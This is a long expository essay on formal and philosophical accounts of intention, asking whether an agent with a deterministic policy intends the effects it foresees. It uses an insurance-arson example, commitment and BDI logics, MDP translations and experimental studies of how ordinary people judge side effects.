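# Can an agent with a deterministic policy intend the outcomes it foresees? Formal accounts of intention

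## What it means to intend, to foresee and to follow a deterministic policy

An agent intends an outcome when it acts in order to bring that outcome about, and foresees an outcome when it expects the outcome to follow from what it does. Agents often foresee outcomes they don't intend. For example, a commuter knows that driving to work will wear down her tyres, but she doesn't drive for that reason. The distinction matters in criminal law because some acts are offences only when done for a certain purpose. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), which attempts to apply legal ideas of intent to computer programs, gives the example of spoofing on financial markets. Traders cancel orders every day, but placing an order becomes spoofing when the trader means from the outset to cancel it before execution, and so to mislead others about supply and demand.

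Intended effects are harder to distinguish from merely foreseen ones when an agent has a deterministic policy, which assigns exactly one action to each state the agent can be in. Suppose the agent also knows in advance everything its action will lead to. Then every effect is foreseen, and every effect is inevitable given the state, the policy and the facts. If the agent still intends some effects and not others, neither inevitability nor knowledge can explain why. A sceptic may doubt that such an agent intends anything at all.

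*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a consensus on a formal definition of intention an open problem, and notes that the computer scientists Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, described the search for one as the road to hell. Ashton quotes Lord Bridge's advice to trial judges in the English murder case *R v Moloney* not to elaborate on the meaning of intent and to "leave it to the jury's good sense". Existing formal proposals base intention on different things: commitment to a plan, a desire that causes the outcome, the reason for choosing one policy over another, near-certain foresight, or how close a policy comes to the best one for reaching the outcome.

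### The intention with which one acts

The word "intention" has several uses, and only one is at issue in the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three. A person may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, which is an intention for the future. She may type with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, which is the intention with which she acts. And she may simply be typing intentionally. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought it implausible that the word just means different things in these cases, and much of the philosophy of intention since has tried to explain how the three uses are related.

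The puzzle about foreseen effects concerns the intention with which an agent acts, meaning the results it acts to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this kind of intention.

Acting intentionally is a looser notion than acting with an intention. In the encyclopedia's example, which goes back to Anscombe, a man earns his pay by pumping water into the cistern of a house. He discovers that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. On this view, he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he intended to pump the water and neither wanted nor intended to harm them. So showing that an agent did something intentionally does not show that it acted with the intention of doing it, and much confusion about side effects comes from conflating the two.

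The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent them. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have intentionality. Despite the similar name, this is different from intending an outcome. If an agent expects a car to burn, its belief is about the car and so has intentionality, whether or not the agent intends the car any harm.

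According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. The same behaviour can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a man who strikes a match at night may light his way intentionally and wake the dog unintentionally with the same movement. Formal accounts deal with this by treating each outcome separately, where an outcome is a variable taking a particular value, such as "the insurance is paid". Lighting the way and waking the dog then have separate variables, so nobody has to decide which is the true description of the movement.

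### The garage model

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance payment. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. They assign no utilities, so the numbers below are this report's own. Their graph has an arrow directly from Bob's decision to the payment. This report places the fire and the ruined garage between them, so that the example has means to judge as well as an end.

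Bob can burn the garage or leave it. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each state or observation, such as "burn if the insurance cover is in force, otherwise leave". This policy is deterministic because it gives a single action for each case, unlike "toss a coin and burn on heads". The models that Ward and colleagues use allow only deterministic policies, but they can still represent the coin toss. The modeller treats the result as a private observation, and the policy maps heads to burning and tails to leaving.

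Utility measures numerically how good a result is for the agent. The payment raises Bob's utility by 10, the loss of Alice's car lowers it by 3 because he likes or fears her, and the work of setting the fire lowers it by 1.

| Outcome | What brings it about | Contribution to Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fire | Bob's decision to burn | 0 |
| The garage is destroyed | The fire | 0 |
| The insurance is paid | The destruction of the garage | +10 |
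| Alice's car is destroyed | The fire | −3 |

Burning therefore yields 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, and leaving yields 0. Bob foresees all of this, and he burns the garage.

Set out this way, the story is close to a structural causal influence model, which is a causal graph with decision, chance and utility variables and equations linking them. The variables are *B* for burning, *F* for the fire, *G* for the ruined garage, *I* for the payment and *C* for the ruined car, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The equations are *F* = *B*, *G* = *F*, *I* = *G* and *C* = *F*, and Bob's utility is *U* = 10*I* − 3*C* − *B*. Only the decision *B* has no equation, and the policy sets its value.

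Such a model can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues treat the second as standard for questions of intent, because what an agent intends depends on what it believes. In the garage model the two are the same, because all of Bob's beliefs are true.

A setting assigns a value to every background variable that the agent does not control, for example "the match is dry and the insurer is solvent". Given a setting and a policy, every variable in the model takes exactly one value. The garage model needs only one setting because it has no background variable that makes a difference. With more than one setting, the agent's expected utility is the average of its utility across the settings, weighted by their probabilities. If the insurer paid out only with probability *p*, burning would have an expected utility of 10*p* − 4, and Bob would prefer it to leaving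 whenever *p* was above 0.4.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If a regulator forbids the insurer to pay anyone, this sets *I* to 0 and cuts the link between the ruined garage and the payment. Burning would then yield −4, and Bob would do better to leave the garage alone. If instead someone makes Alice's car fireproof, this sets *C* to 0, and burning would yield 9. An intervention can affect other variables only if they are downstream of the one it sets. A neighbour who learns that no payment has arrived can infer that the garage is still standing, but she can infer nothing about the garage from a ban on payments.

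Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Bob's problem fits this form. He starts in a state where the garage is standing. If he burns it, he loses 1 and moves with probability 1 to a state where the garage and car have burned down. There he collects 10 and loses 3, and the process ends.

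A value function gives the total reward an agent expects from a state onward if it keeps to its policy. Under the policy of burning, the value of the state with the ashes is 7 and the value of the starting state is 6. Under the policy of leaving, the starting state is worth 0. A payment of 7 with no damage to any car would give the same value as the ashes, so we can't tell from the value function alone which outcomes Bob cares about.

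### What a good account has to deliver

All four outcomes in the table happen if Bob burns the garage, and none happens if he leaves it. Because they occur in exactly the same cases, no account can distinguish them by when they occur. The same difficulty arises in logic with closure principles, which are rules that extend an agent's intentions from one proposition to others that follow from it. The rule "whoever intends something also intends whatever must come with it" would extend Bob's intention from the payment to the car. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) addresses the problem of side effects with a logic in which several closure principles fail. A hyperintensional distinction can separate propositions that are true in exactly the same possible cases, as is needed to separate the payment from the car.

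In the garage model, utility or causal position might distinguish the outcomes Bob intends from those he merely foresees. Bob likes the payment and dislikes losing the car, but utility alone is too crude a test, since the fire and the ruined garage are worth nothing to him and he plainly set the fire on purpose. The fire and the ruined garage lie on the causal path from his decision to the payment, while the loss of the car lies on a side branch. But it is hard to explain from causal position alone why the path to the payment is the main path and the path to the car is the side branch. An account of intention seems to need both criteria, and existing accounts differ over how to combine them.

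*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a rough test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes that the act might produce it, and acts because of that belief. Bob meets all three conditions for the payment but fails the first for the car. The fire is less clear, because he wants it only as a means to the payment. The paper also quotes a test that handles the fire better, on which an agent intends the effects whose absence would make the action a failure in the agent's own eyes. Bob intends the fire on this test, because if the match goes out he gets no payment and has failed. He would still succeed if the car survived, and would be 3 better off.

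So a good account should imply that Bob intends the payment as his end, and that he intends the fire and the destruction of the garage as a means, which is an outcome the agent brings about because it leads to a further outcome the agent wants. It should also settle whether he intends the destruction of Alice's car, and explain why. Ward and colleagues hold that he does not. Many lawyers would reply that a near-certain side effect can count as "obliquely" intended, and moral philosophers have the doctrine of double effect for such cases. An account does not fail merely by giving one of these answers about the car, whereas it would fail if it implied that Bob did not intend the payment.

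### Ashton's requirements

The verdicts on Bob test an account of intention against a single case. Ashton lists twelve more general requirements, drawn mostly from English and American criminal law, and several are directly relevant to the puzzle.

To intend a result, an agent needs a causal link between its action and that result. A spectator at a football match cannot intend the outcome of the game unless she believes that something she can do would affect it. Wanting or planning a result is not enough, and Ashton adds that nobody intends to win the lottery before buying a ticket. The list also includes the condition that the agent be free to choose its action, which is the condition an objection from determinism would challenge.

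To intend a result, an agent must foresee it, based on its own beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues retell a philosophers' story about Louis, who sets out by car to kill his uncle. His nerves make him drive so badly that he runs over a pedestrian, and the dead man is his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death because he did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. An agent can foresee a result in this sense even if it thinks the result is unlikely. An assassin who fires from very far away, expecting to miss, still intends the death if the shot happens to hit. Similarly, if the payment were worth 1,000 to Bob and had a 1 per cent chance of arriving, burning would still have an expected utility of 6, and he would still be doing it for the money.

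Intent also has to be independent of success. Whether Bob intends to collect the insurance depends on his state of mind when he strikes the match, so a later refusal by the insurer cannot change it. Even if his cover lapsed last week without his knowledge, he still burns the garage intending to be paid. In English law, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 allows a person to be guilty of attempting an offence that the facts make impossible, provided that it would have been an offence had the facts been as he believed.

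Another principle is the consistency of means and ends, by which an agent that intends a final result also intends the intermediate results that have to come first. Ashton cites the English case of Smith, who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, however much he disapproved of corruption, because the bribe was his means of exposing it. By the same reasoning, Bob cannot say that he intended only the payment and that the fire was incidental. He can say this more plausibly of the car, since he would have been paid even if Alice had not been harmed.

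The last of these requirements is commitment. An agent can intend a result that depends on its own future actions only if it is committed to taking those actions. If Bob bought petrol on Monday but is still deciding whether to start a fire on Friday, he has a possible plan but does not yet intend the fire. An agent with a fixed deterministic policy seems to have an advantage here, because its policy already settles what it will do on Friday in every state it might be in. Ashton suggests that this is arguably true of programs that run on a static policy and no longer learn. On that view, having exactly one action for each state, which cast doubt on the agent's intentions, would satisfy one of the requirements for intention.

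## Intention as commitment to a plan

For the philosopher Michael Bratman, commitment distinguishes an intention from a desire. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people adopt early and fill in later. A woman who wants to go hiking on Saturday but also wants to stay at home still has to choose. Once she intends to go hiking, she can stop weighing the two options and start looking for a map.

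Other philosophers had tried to explain intention as a combination of desire and belief. This is plausible for an action in progress. For example, Bob burns his garage because he wants the insurance money and believes that a fire will get it for him. But people also intend to do things later, and Bratman observes that they may never act on these intentions, perhaps because they die first. So an intention for the future cannot in general be a relation between a desire, a belief and an action. A defender of the desire-and-belief account could reply that the intention is just the desire and the belief, whether or not the person acts. On Bratman's view this leaves out the commitment, because Bob could want the money for years, and know that a fire would get it, without having decided to burn the garage.

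Belief alone is also not enough to account for intention. In *Intentions*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh discusses a proposal that an agent intends an action if it believes it will carry out a plan containing that action. He objects that an agent can believe it will do something without being committed to trying again if the first attempt fails.

### Does Bob intend to destroy the car?

On Bratman's account, an intention settles what to do and then shapes what the agent thinks about and does next. An agent that intends a result has to work out how to achieve it, and rules out options that conflict with the intention. The agent also keeps track of whether its attempts have worked, and tries again if they have not. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists all of these among the requirements for a formal theory that derive from Bratman's work.

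An expected side effect need not do any of this. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Bratman's example of two bombers. Terror Bomber kills children as a means of weakening the enemy. Strategic Bomber destroys a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill the children nearby. He has taken their deaths seriously into account, but they are "only an expected side effect" for him. Bratman is interested here in the psychology behind this distinction. The doctrine of double effect addresses whether it also makes a moral difference.

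The same tests apply to Bob. He looks for ways to start a fire and buys petrol, but he does not look for ways to destroy the car. If Alice asks to park elsewhere that night, he has good reason to agree. By contrast, his plan gives him a reason to turn down a free sprinkler system for the garage.

To see whether Bob tries again, suppose he can act a second time with 1 more unit of effort. If the match went out, striking another will still bring him 6, so he strikes it. If the garage burned but the car survived, smashing the car would take 1 unit of effort and lower his utility by 3, so he leaves it alone. Bob therefore intends the payment and the fire, and only expects the loss of the car. Singh reports Bratman's further argument that intending the side effect would be irrational because it would distract the agent from what it really intends.

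One objection is that Bob counted the loss of the car against burning the garage and burned it anyway, so he seems to have decided on the whole package, including the loss of the car. If people intend whatever they decide on, he intended to destroy the car. Bratman's view therefore requires denying that people intend everything they decide on. The three tests give a reason to deny it, since after the decision the payment guides what Bob does and the loss of the car does not.

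Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, suggests instead that intending relates an agent to an action and an alternative. It can seem wrong to say that an agent intends a side effect, yet acceptable to say that the agent intends it rather than something else. So it might be false that Bob intends to destroy the car, but true that he intends to destroy it rather than give up the money.

Another difficulty is that Bratman starts from intentions for the future, whereas the puzzle about foreseen effects concerns the intention with which an agent acts. Conradie (2014), in *Towards a convincing account of intention*, reads Bratman as reducing other uses of "intention" to intention for the future, and concludes that his account does not meet all the requirements for a convincing theory. A man who suddenly remembers the insurance on a garage and sets fire to it on impulse has made no earlier plan,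 but he still does it for the money. The tests can still be applied to him if they concern what he would do next, regardless of what he had planned.

### Cohen and Levesque's logic

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned these ideas into a formal logic, partly as a specification for artificial agents. The logic represents the future as a set of possible courses of events. An agent believes whatever is true in all the courses it considers possible, and it chooses some of those courses. A statement is a goal, in a weak sense, if it is true in every course the agent has chosen.

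The persistent goal adds commitment to the account. In the definition Creel and colleagues set out, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it has chosen that *p* will be true later, believes that *p* is not true now, and will not give up this choice until it believes that *p* has come true or never will. To intend *p*, the agent must have the persistent goal of bringing *p* about through its own action. It must also believe, just before acting, that some action of its own will bring *p* about, and must not have chosen that the particular action it takes fail to do so.

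This logic has a problem with side effects. An agent can only choose among courses of events it considers possible, and Bob believes that the car burns in every course in which he burns the garage. If he chooses the fire, he therefore also chooses the ruined car. Cohen and Levesque accept this result for choice but use persistence to avoid it for intention. Suppose that before striking the match, Bob learns that the wind may carry the flames away from the car. He can now choose a course in which the car survives, although he knows it might still burn. If he does, he has dropped the ruined car as a goal without believing it either achieved or impossible, so it was never a persistent goal.

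But the defence from persistence works only if Bob's beliefs change, and in the garage model they do not. He believes throughout that the fire will reach the car, so the car burns in every course he has chosen. He believes that it is intact now, and he keeps to his choice until he sees the wreck. The ruined car thus meets every condition for a persistent goal. It also meets the further conditions for intention, because Bob brings it about by his own action and expected to do so. The logic therefore implies that Bob intends this side effect, although it does not imply that agents in general intend all the side effects they foresee. The defence fails for an agent with complete foresight and settled beliefs.

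Means raise the opposite problem, because they can fail the test of persistence even though they are intended. If Bob learns that his cover has lapsed, he will give up the fire even though the garage could still burn. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow commitments that depend on other conditions, so Bob can be committed to the fire for as long as he intends to be paid. But he is then also committed to the car being ruined for as long as he intends the fire and believes it will spread. Unless the account restricts which conditions a commitment may depend on, it will count the side effect as intended along with the means.

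The best-known published criticisms of the logic are Singh's, which Creel and colleagues summarise and try to answer:

- Cohen and Levesque prove that persistent goals come true under certain conditions, but these conditions do not require the agent to do anything. An agent could adopt some improbable goal and see it come about without acting.
- An agent cannot intend an action it has just performed, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet the case. If Bob's first match goes out, he cannot intend the action of striking another, although trying again is one of the clearest signs of commitment.
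- An agent with two intentions cannot act on both unless it knows in advance how the steps of the two plans will fit together.

Creel and colleagues respond by adding expected outcomes to the definition. A lumberjack who strikes a tree twice can then intend the same type of action again, because the second time he intends a deeper cut. They also distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes it has a sure way to succeed now. They further assume that the agent does not put things off forever. They acknowledge that their version does not fully solve the side-effect problem. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh argues that a theory of commitment must fit the rationality of agents with limited resources, and criticizes Cohen and Levesque's definition for failing to do so.

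### Belief, desire and intention as separate attitudes

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as an attitude of its own, alongside belief and goal, rather than defining it. Researchers call their models BDI models, after belief, desire and intention. Each possible world is a tree whose branches represent the agent's options. The agent has one set of worlds for its beliefs, another for its goals and another for its intentions, and it intends whatever is true in every world of the third set.

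The models also allow different kinds of commitment. If Bob is blindly committed to being paid, he keeps the intention until he believes he has the money. If he is single-minded, he also drops it when he believes payment is no longer possible, for example because the insurer has gone bankrupt. If he is open-minded, he drops it as soon as payment stops being one of his goals.

Rao and Georgeff require a logic in which an agent need not intend the side effects of what it intends, however firmly it believes they will follow. Their example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes this always hurts, but does not intend the pain. The logic allows this because the patient's set of intended worlds can include one where the tooth is filled painlessly, even though she does not believe such a world is possible. Similarly, Bob can intend the fire without intending the loss of the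 car, even if he never doubts the car will burn.

But the logic treats means the same way it treats side effects. Bob believes that he will be paid only if there is a fire, yet the rules allow him to intend the payment without intending the fire. Bratman holds that a rational agent must intend what it believes to be a necessary means, and these rules do not enforce this requirement. The modeller can get the right verdicts by choosing worlds for Bob with a fire in all of them and an intact car in some, but must already know what Bob intends to choose them correctly.

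### From policies to intentions and back

Commitment has little role once an agent has solved a Markov decision process. The agent has an action for every state, including those in which something has gone wrong, so it never has to settle what to do or filter its options. Its earlier plans do not affect what it does unless the state includes a record of them. Two agents with the same policy in the same state act alike, even if one has planned the action for a week and the other has only just arrived there. Computer scientists developed BDI systems largely because they thought that calculating such a policy would take too long in practice, so an agent that already has one lacks the main reason for making plans.

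Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, found a way to translate between the two. In their terms, an "intention" is a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and an "i-plan" is a sequence of actions for reaching it. An i-plan obeys a policy if, in each state along the way, its next action is the one the policy assigns. They prove that a BDI agent's i-plans obey an optimal policy if the agent always picks the best intention and then the best i-plan for it, and breaks ties the same way the policy does. In an unpredictable environment, "best" means having the highest expected utility.

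These are strong assumptions. A BDI agent normally chooses what to achieve before working out how to achieve it. To choose the best intention, it would already need to know what resources each one would require and how likely it was to succeed.

Their practical method for extracting an intention does not need an optimal policy. It follows the policy from the current state until it reaches a state whose value is a local maximum, and takes that state as the intention. When an action could have several results, the method assumes the most likely one, so that the i-plan is a single path rather than a branching tree. The i-plan therefore leaves out what the policy prescribes if something unlikely happens.

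In the garage model, the method moves from the starting state, worth 6, to the ashes, worth 7, and stops there because the process ends. So the method identifies the state with the ashes as Bob's intention. This correctly identifies where Bob is heading, but that state includes the loss of both the garage and the car, and the method gives no way to separate the two losses and identify what he wants.

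In the other direction, from i-plan to policy, Simari and Parsons assign rewards that increase along the i-plan. The action at step *i* gets *i* times the utility of the whole i-plan, and every action off the path gets zero. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, then spreads these values to the remaining states, so that an agent that strays from the path can return to it. The resulting policy is complete and follows the i-plan, but its rewards only specify the route and no longer show what the agent originally valued.

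The policy also reflects only what the agent intends when the policy is built. If Bob changes his mind after a letter from the insurer, a policy built from yesterday's plan may still prescribe burning the garage. Simari and Parsons could avoid this by working out what the BDI agent would intend in every state, but they estimate that this would take at least as much computation as solving the decision process directly.

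### Finding commitment in a learned policy

The main limit of the commitment view is that its logics start from attitudes that a learned policy does not supply. Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a primitive. Creel's thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005), points out that Cohen and Levesque instead define intention in terms of more basic notions. These are belief and choice, which the modeller also has to supply. A trained program may consist only of a rule that maps states to actions, and neither logic explains how to identify the program's intentions from that rule.

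A defender of the view can reply that commitment shows in behaviour over time. Singh argues that a theory of intention should not require an agent to have explicit internal plans, because people often ascribe intentions to systems without knowing how they work. If Bob's policy covers enough states, an observer can look up what he does when the match goes out and what he does when the car survives. This requires a richer model than the original, in which the fire and the loss of the car always occur together.

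Even then, trying again does not prove commitment in Bratman's sense. Suppose that after the first match goes out, a buyer offers Bob 6.5 for the garage as it stands. An agent that recalculates at every step will sell, because striking another match would bring only 6. An agent committed to its plan might not consider the offer. An agent with an optimal policy would always sell, so it shows no attachment to a plan for the plan's sake. This difference matters less for deciding which effects Bob intends, because without the offer both kinds of agent would strike another match, and neither would try to destroy the car if it survived.

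## Intention as an outcome caused by a desire for it

An older theory than the commitment view explains intention by what caused the act rather than by what the agent does after deciding. For Donald Davidson, a person acts intentionally when her own beliefs and desires cause what she does. In his 1963 version, quoted by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, an agent's "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind.

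Bob can have a reason to strike the match without acting for that reason. He might want the money and also want to be rid of an ugly building, but if only the money moved him, he did it for the money. On Davidson's view, being moved by a reason means that the reason causes the act. This suggests sorting foreseen effects by whether a desire for them caused the act. Bob has no desire for the loss of Alice's car, so no such desire can have caused the fire.

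### Causes of the wrong kind

But a desire can cause what the agent wants without the agent doing it intentionally, which philosophers call deviant causation. In the standard example, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm, Louis plans to kill his uncle, and the plan makes him so nervous that he accidentally runs his uncle over. The uncle would still be alive if Louis had not wanted him dead, so the desire caused the death, but Louis did not kill him intentionally.

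Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so a defender of the theory could also require a matching belief. Davidson gave an example that shows why this is not enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire fit the outcome and help to cause it, but he never chose to let go. Davidson concluded that the belief and desire have to cause the act "in the right way". He had no theory of what the right way was, and as Di Nucci notes, he offered only necessary conditions for acting intentionally.

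### Quillien and German's definition

In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German (2021) try to fill this gap with a psychological theory of the concept ordinary people apply when they call something intentional, rather than a theory of what intentional action really is. This makes "the right way" easier to specify, because it need only be the way people usually expect desires to work.

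On their definition, an agent did X intentionally to the extent that X depended causally on how much the agent wanted X to happen, or wanted it not to happen. They use the term "attitude" instead of "desire" for the value an agent puts on an outcome, which can be negative, zero or positive. Attitudes usually affect outcomes through decisions. Attitudes and beliefs together determine the expected utility of each available action, the agent tends to choose the action with the highest expected utility, and that action brings about the outcome.

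The climber's desire instead caused the outcome by unnerving him, without any comparison of options. Quillien and German add the case of a king whose advisers have put a sensor on his head. The advisers learn from it that he would favour a new bridge if asked, and they build one without asking. The king's wish caused the bridge to be built, but he did not build it intentionally, because he made no decision.

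The definition does not mention belief, which matters only because a desire for an outcome usually affects a choice through beliefs about what the choice will bring about. If Bob thought that the insurer was equally likely to pay whether or not he burned the garage, the money would favour neither option, so his desire for it could not affect his choice. It can affect his choice if he thinks that burning the garage raises the chance of payment even slightly.

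The words "to the extent that" are there because people treat some causes as stronger than others. When lightning sets fire to a forest, most people name the lightning as the cause and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Quillien and German's explanation is that people imagine various ways things could have gone, and rate a cause as strong if it correlates with its effect across these alternatives. People can easily imagine the forest without lightning, but not without oxygen. They also find it easier to imagine someone keeping a rule than breaking one. If a car runs a red light and hits another, they ask what would have happened if it had stopped, but seldom ask the same about the other car stopping at the green light.

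Louis's case then differs from the climber's. People can easily imagine the uncle crossing the road a minute later and surviving, however much Louis wants him dead, so they should see the desire as only a weak cause of the death.

### Testing the definition

If the definition is right, ratings of causation and intentionality should rise and fall together. Quillien and German first gave 195 people nineteen short sentences such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". Half rated how intentional each event was, and the other half rated how far it depended on whether Anne wanted it. The two sets of average ratings had a correlation of 0.96, but most theories would agree about sweating and watering plants, so the less ordinary cases are a better test.

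In a version of the nephew case, 201 people read about a woman who intends to kill a man she hates. She is driving to buy a gun when he steps into the road. In one variant she recognises him and accelerates, and in the other she does not recognise him and brakes too late.

In another study, a committee of two votes on whether to fund a professor's computers. One member nearly always votes yes and the other nearly always votes no, but this time both vote yes. For some participants, approval needed both votes, and for others one was enough. Quillien and German recruited 199 people and excluded 61 who failed a check. They report a final sample of 133, although 199 minus 61 is 138.

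The last study, with 263 people, used a scenario set in an office where employees have chips in their heads. In one version, the air conditioning comes on if an employee thinks a request for cooler air. In the other, it comes on when the chip detects that the employee would say yes if asked, much as the sensor did with the king. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Situation | Causation | Intentionality |
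|---|---|---|
| Driver recognises the man and accelerates | 6.17 | 6.78 |
| Driver hits him by accident | 3.48 | 2.76 |
| Both votes needed: the member who usually votes no | 5.57 | 5.67 |
| Both votes needed: the member who usually votes yes | 4.58 | 5.22 |
| One vote enough: the member who usually votes no | 4.20 | 4.83 |
| One vote enough: the member who usually votes yes | 4.95 | 5.39 |
| Employees request cooler air | 5.22 | 5.26 |
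| Chip detects that they would like it | 4.64 | 3.15 |

The committee study is the most informative, although its intentionality ratings differ by only about half a point. When approval needed both votes, people rated the unusual yes vote as more intentional than the usual one. When one vote was enough, they rated it as less intentional. Counterfactual models of causal judgement predict this reversal. Several rival theories predict no reversal, because they hold that people see a departure from a norm as more intentional, either because they want to blame someone or because unusual behaviour reveals more about what a person wants. Participants said that the unusual vote revealed more about the voter, but they said so under both voting rules.

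The office study also addresses the worry that people treat the question about causation as a question about intention. When the chip acted on its own, ratings of intentionality fell by about two points but ratings of causation fell by only about half a point, so participants distinguished the two questions.

The evidence on weak belief is thinner. Each of 66 people read one of three stories in which someone succeeds against his own expectations. A bowler knocks down pins that his friends have told him weigh 200 pounds each. A worker shuts down a reactor without the key card he thinks he needs. A gunman fires a rifle he believes is empty and kills his victim. On average, participants rated the statement that the agent believed he would succeed at only 2.24, and the statement that he did it intentionally at 4.64, which is close to the middle of the scale. The gunman is also an odd example.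 He pulls the trigger to release his anger, convinced that it will have no effect, so it is hard to say that he fires in order to kill, even if people say he killed intentionally.

### Success by luck

In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien later applied the definition to successes that depend heavily on luck. If a poor marksman's hand slips and he still hits the bull's-eye, it is easy to imagine him missing even though he wanted to hit it just as much. The link between his desire and the outcome is weak, so people should be reluctant to call the hit intentional. Quillien's 198 participants rated both causation and intentionality lower for the poor marksman than for an expert. The gap was much smaller when the marksman was shooting his aunt for her money. Quillien and German had already conceded that existing models of causal judgement make no clear prediction about the aunt case, because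 the wicked desire should strengthen the link and the luck should weaken it.

In another experiment, 142 people read about a girl who wants a green gumball and presses the button marked G, either knowing what the button does or guessing. The machine either works and draws from the mostly green container, or malfunctions and draws from the mostly purple one. She gets a green gumball every time. Although her state of mind was the same whether or not the machine worked, average ratings of intentionality were 4.65 when it worked and 3.14 when it did not. The difference was larger when she knew what the button did.

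Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) offer a rival explanation based on know-how. In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, they argue that luck in how a person acquired her beliefs can undermine both her knowledge of how to do something and the claim that she did it intentionally. Quillien also asked participants about know-how, and found that their causal ratings predicted their intentionality ratings better than their know-how ratings did. But causal judgement accounted for only 45 to 64 per cent of the effects he studied, and the analyses assume the causal order that his theory proposes. He describes the evidence as mostly correlational.

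His remaining experiment, with 673 people, shows that this concept differs from the intention with which an agent acts. In one story, Joan pulls a lever that will shoot an arrow down one of ten paths at random. She wants to kill Bill, who is standing at the end of path eight, and the arrow goes that way. The average rating for "intentionally" was 6.01 for killing Bill but 2.62 for sending the arrow down path eight, although that was how she killed him. These ratings do not fit Ashton's principle that whoever intends an end also intends the means. In the other story, Sally pushes a button in the hope of drawing a green ball and winning a car, and she wins. Winning the car was her whole purpose, yet people gave "Sally intentionally won the car" an average rating of only 2.70. Causal ratings again did not fully explain the intentionality ratings, which were slightly higher for the car than for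 the ball even though the causal ratings were the same.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

The best-known evidence on how people ordinarily judge side effects comes from *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003), which surveyed 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company chairman who is told that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of these readers, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77 per cent of them said that he did not help the environment intentionally.

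Knobe found a similar split among 42 people who read about a lieutenant who orders soldiers up a hill and doesn't care whether this puts them in the line of fire or takes them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave much more blame for the harm than praise for the help. Knobe suggested that this difference might explain why they applied the word "intentionally" unevenly.

Quillien and German explain the asymmetry by causation. People expect a chairman to care about the environment, so the alternative that comes to mind is a chairman who cares more. If he cared enough, he would reject the harmful program, and there would be no harm. He would still approve the helpful program, so the help would come anyway. The harm therefore depends on his attitude in a way that the help does not. They asked 198 people to rate, on a nine-point scale, their agreement that his not caring caused the result.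 Agreement averaged 7.23 for harm and 4.42 for help, and the ratings of intentionality were 7.26 and 3.06. They acknowledge that this result is not very surprising, because other researchers had found the same asymmetry in many other kinds of judgement.

People may not mean what they seem to mean when they call the harm intentional. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, let people choose between several descriptions of what the agent did. People seldom chose the one in which he brought about the side effect intentionally, and they distinguished this from bringing it about knowingly, even when the act was immoral. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, found that people interpret the question about harm as being about whether the agent acted intentionally, knowing that harm would follow. If so,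 people who answer yes to Knobe's question may mean only that the chairman made his decision intentionally and foresaw the harm, not that he was aiming at it.

People apply the adverb "intentionally" to the chairman's action more readily than they ascribe an "intention" to him. Knobe and Burra report in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that 87 per cent of one group said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 29 per cent of another group said he had an intention to harm it. Because different people had answered the two questions, the philosopher Hugh McCann put both to the same people, who might have felt obliged to be consistent. The gap widened, with 80 per cent saying the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 12 per cent saying he had an intention to harm it.

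### The payment and the car

Let *v* be the value Bob puts on the payment and *d* be how strongly he dislikes losing Alice's car. Burning the garage is worth *v* − *d* − 1 to him, and he does it if this is above zero. If *d* is 3, he burns it only if *v* is more than 4. If *v* is 10, he burns it only if *d* is less than 9. Both outcomes therefore depend on his attitudes, which affect his decision in the usual way, through expected utility. On Quillien and German's definition, Bob destroys the car intentionally, at least to some degree.

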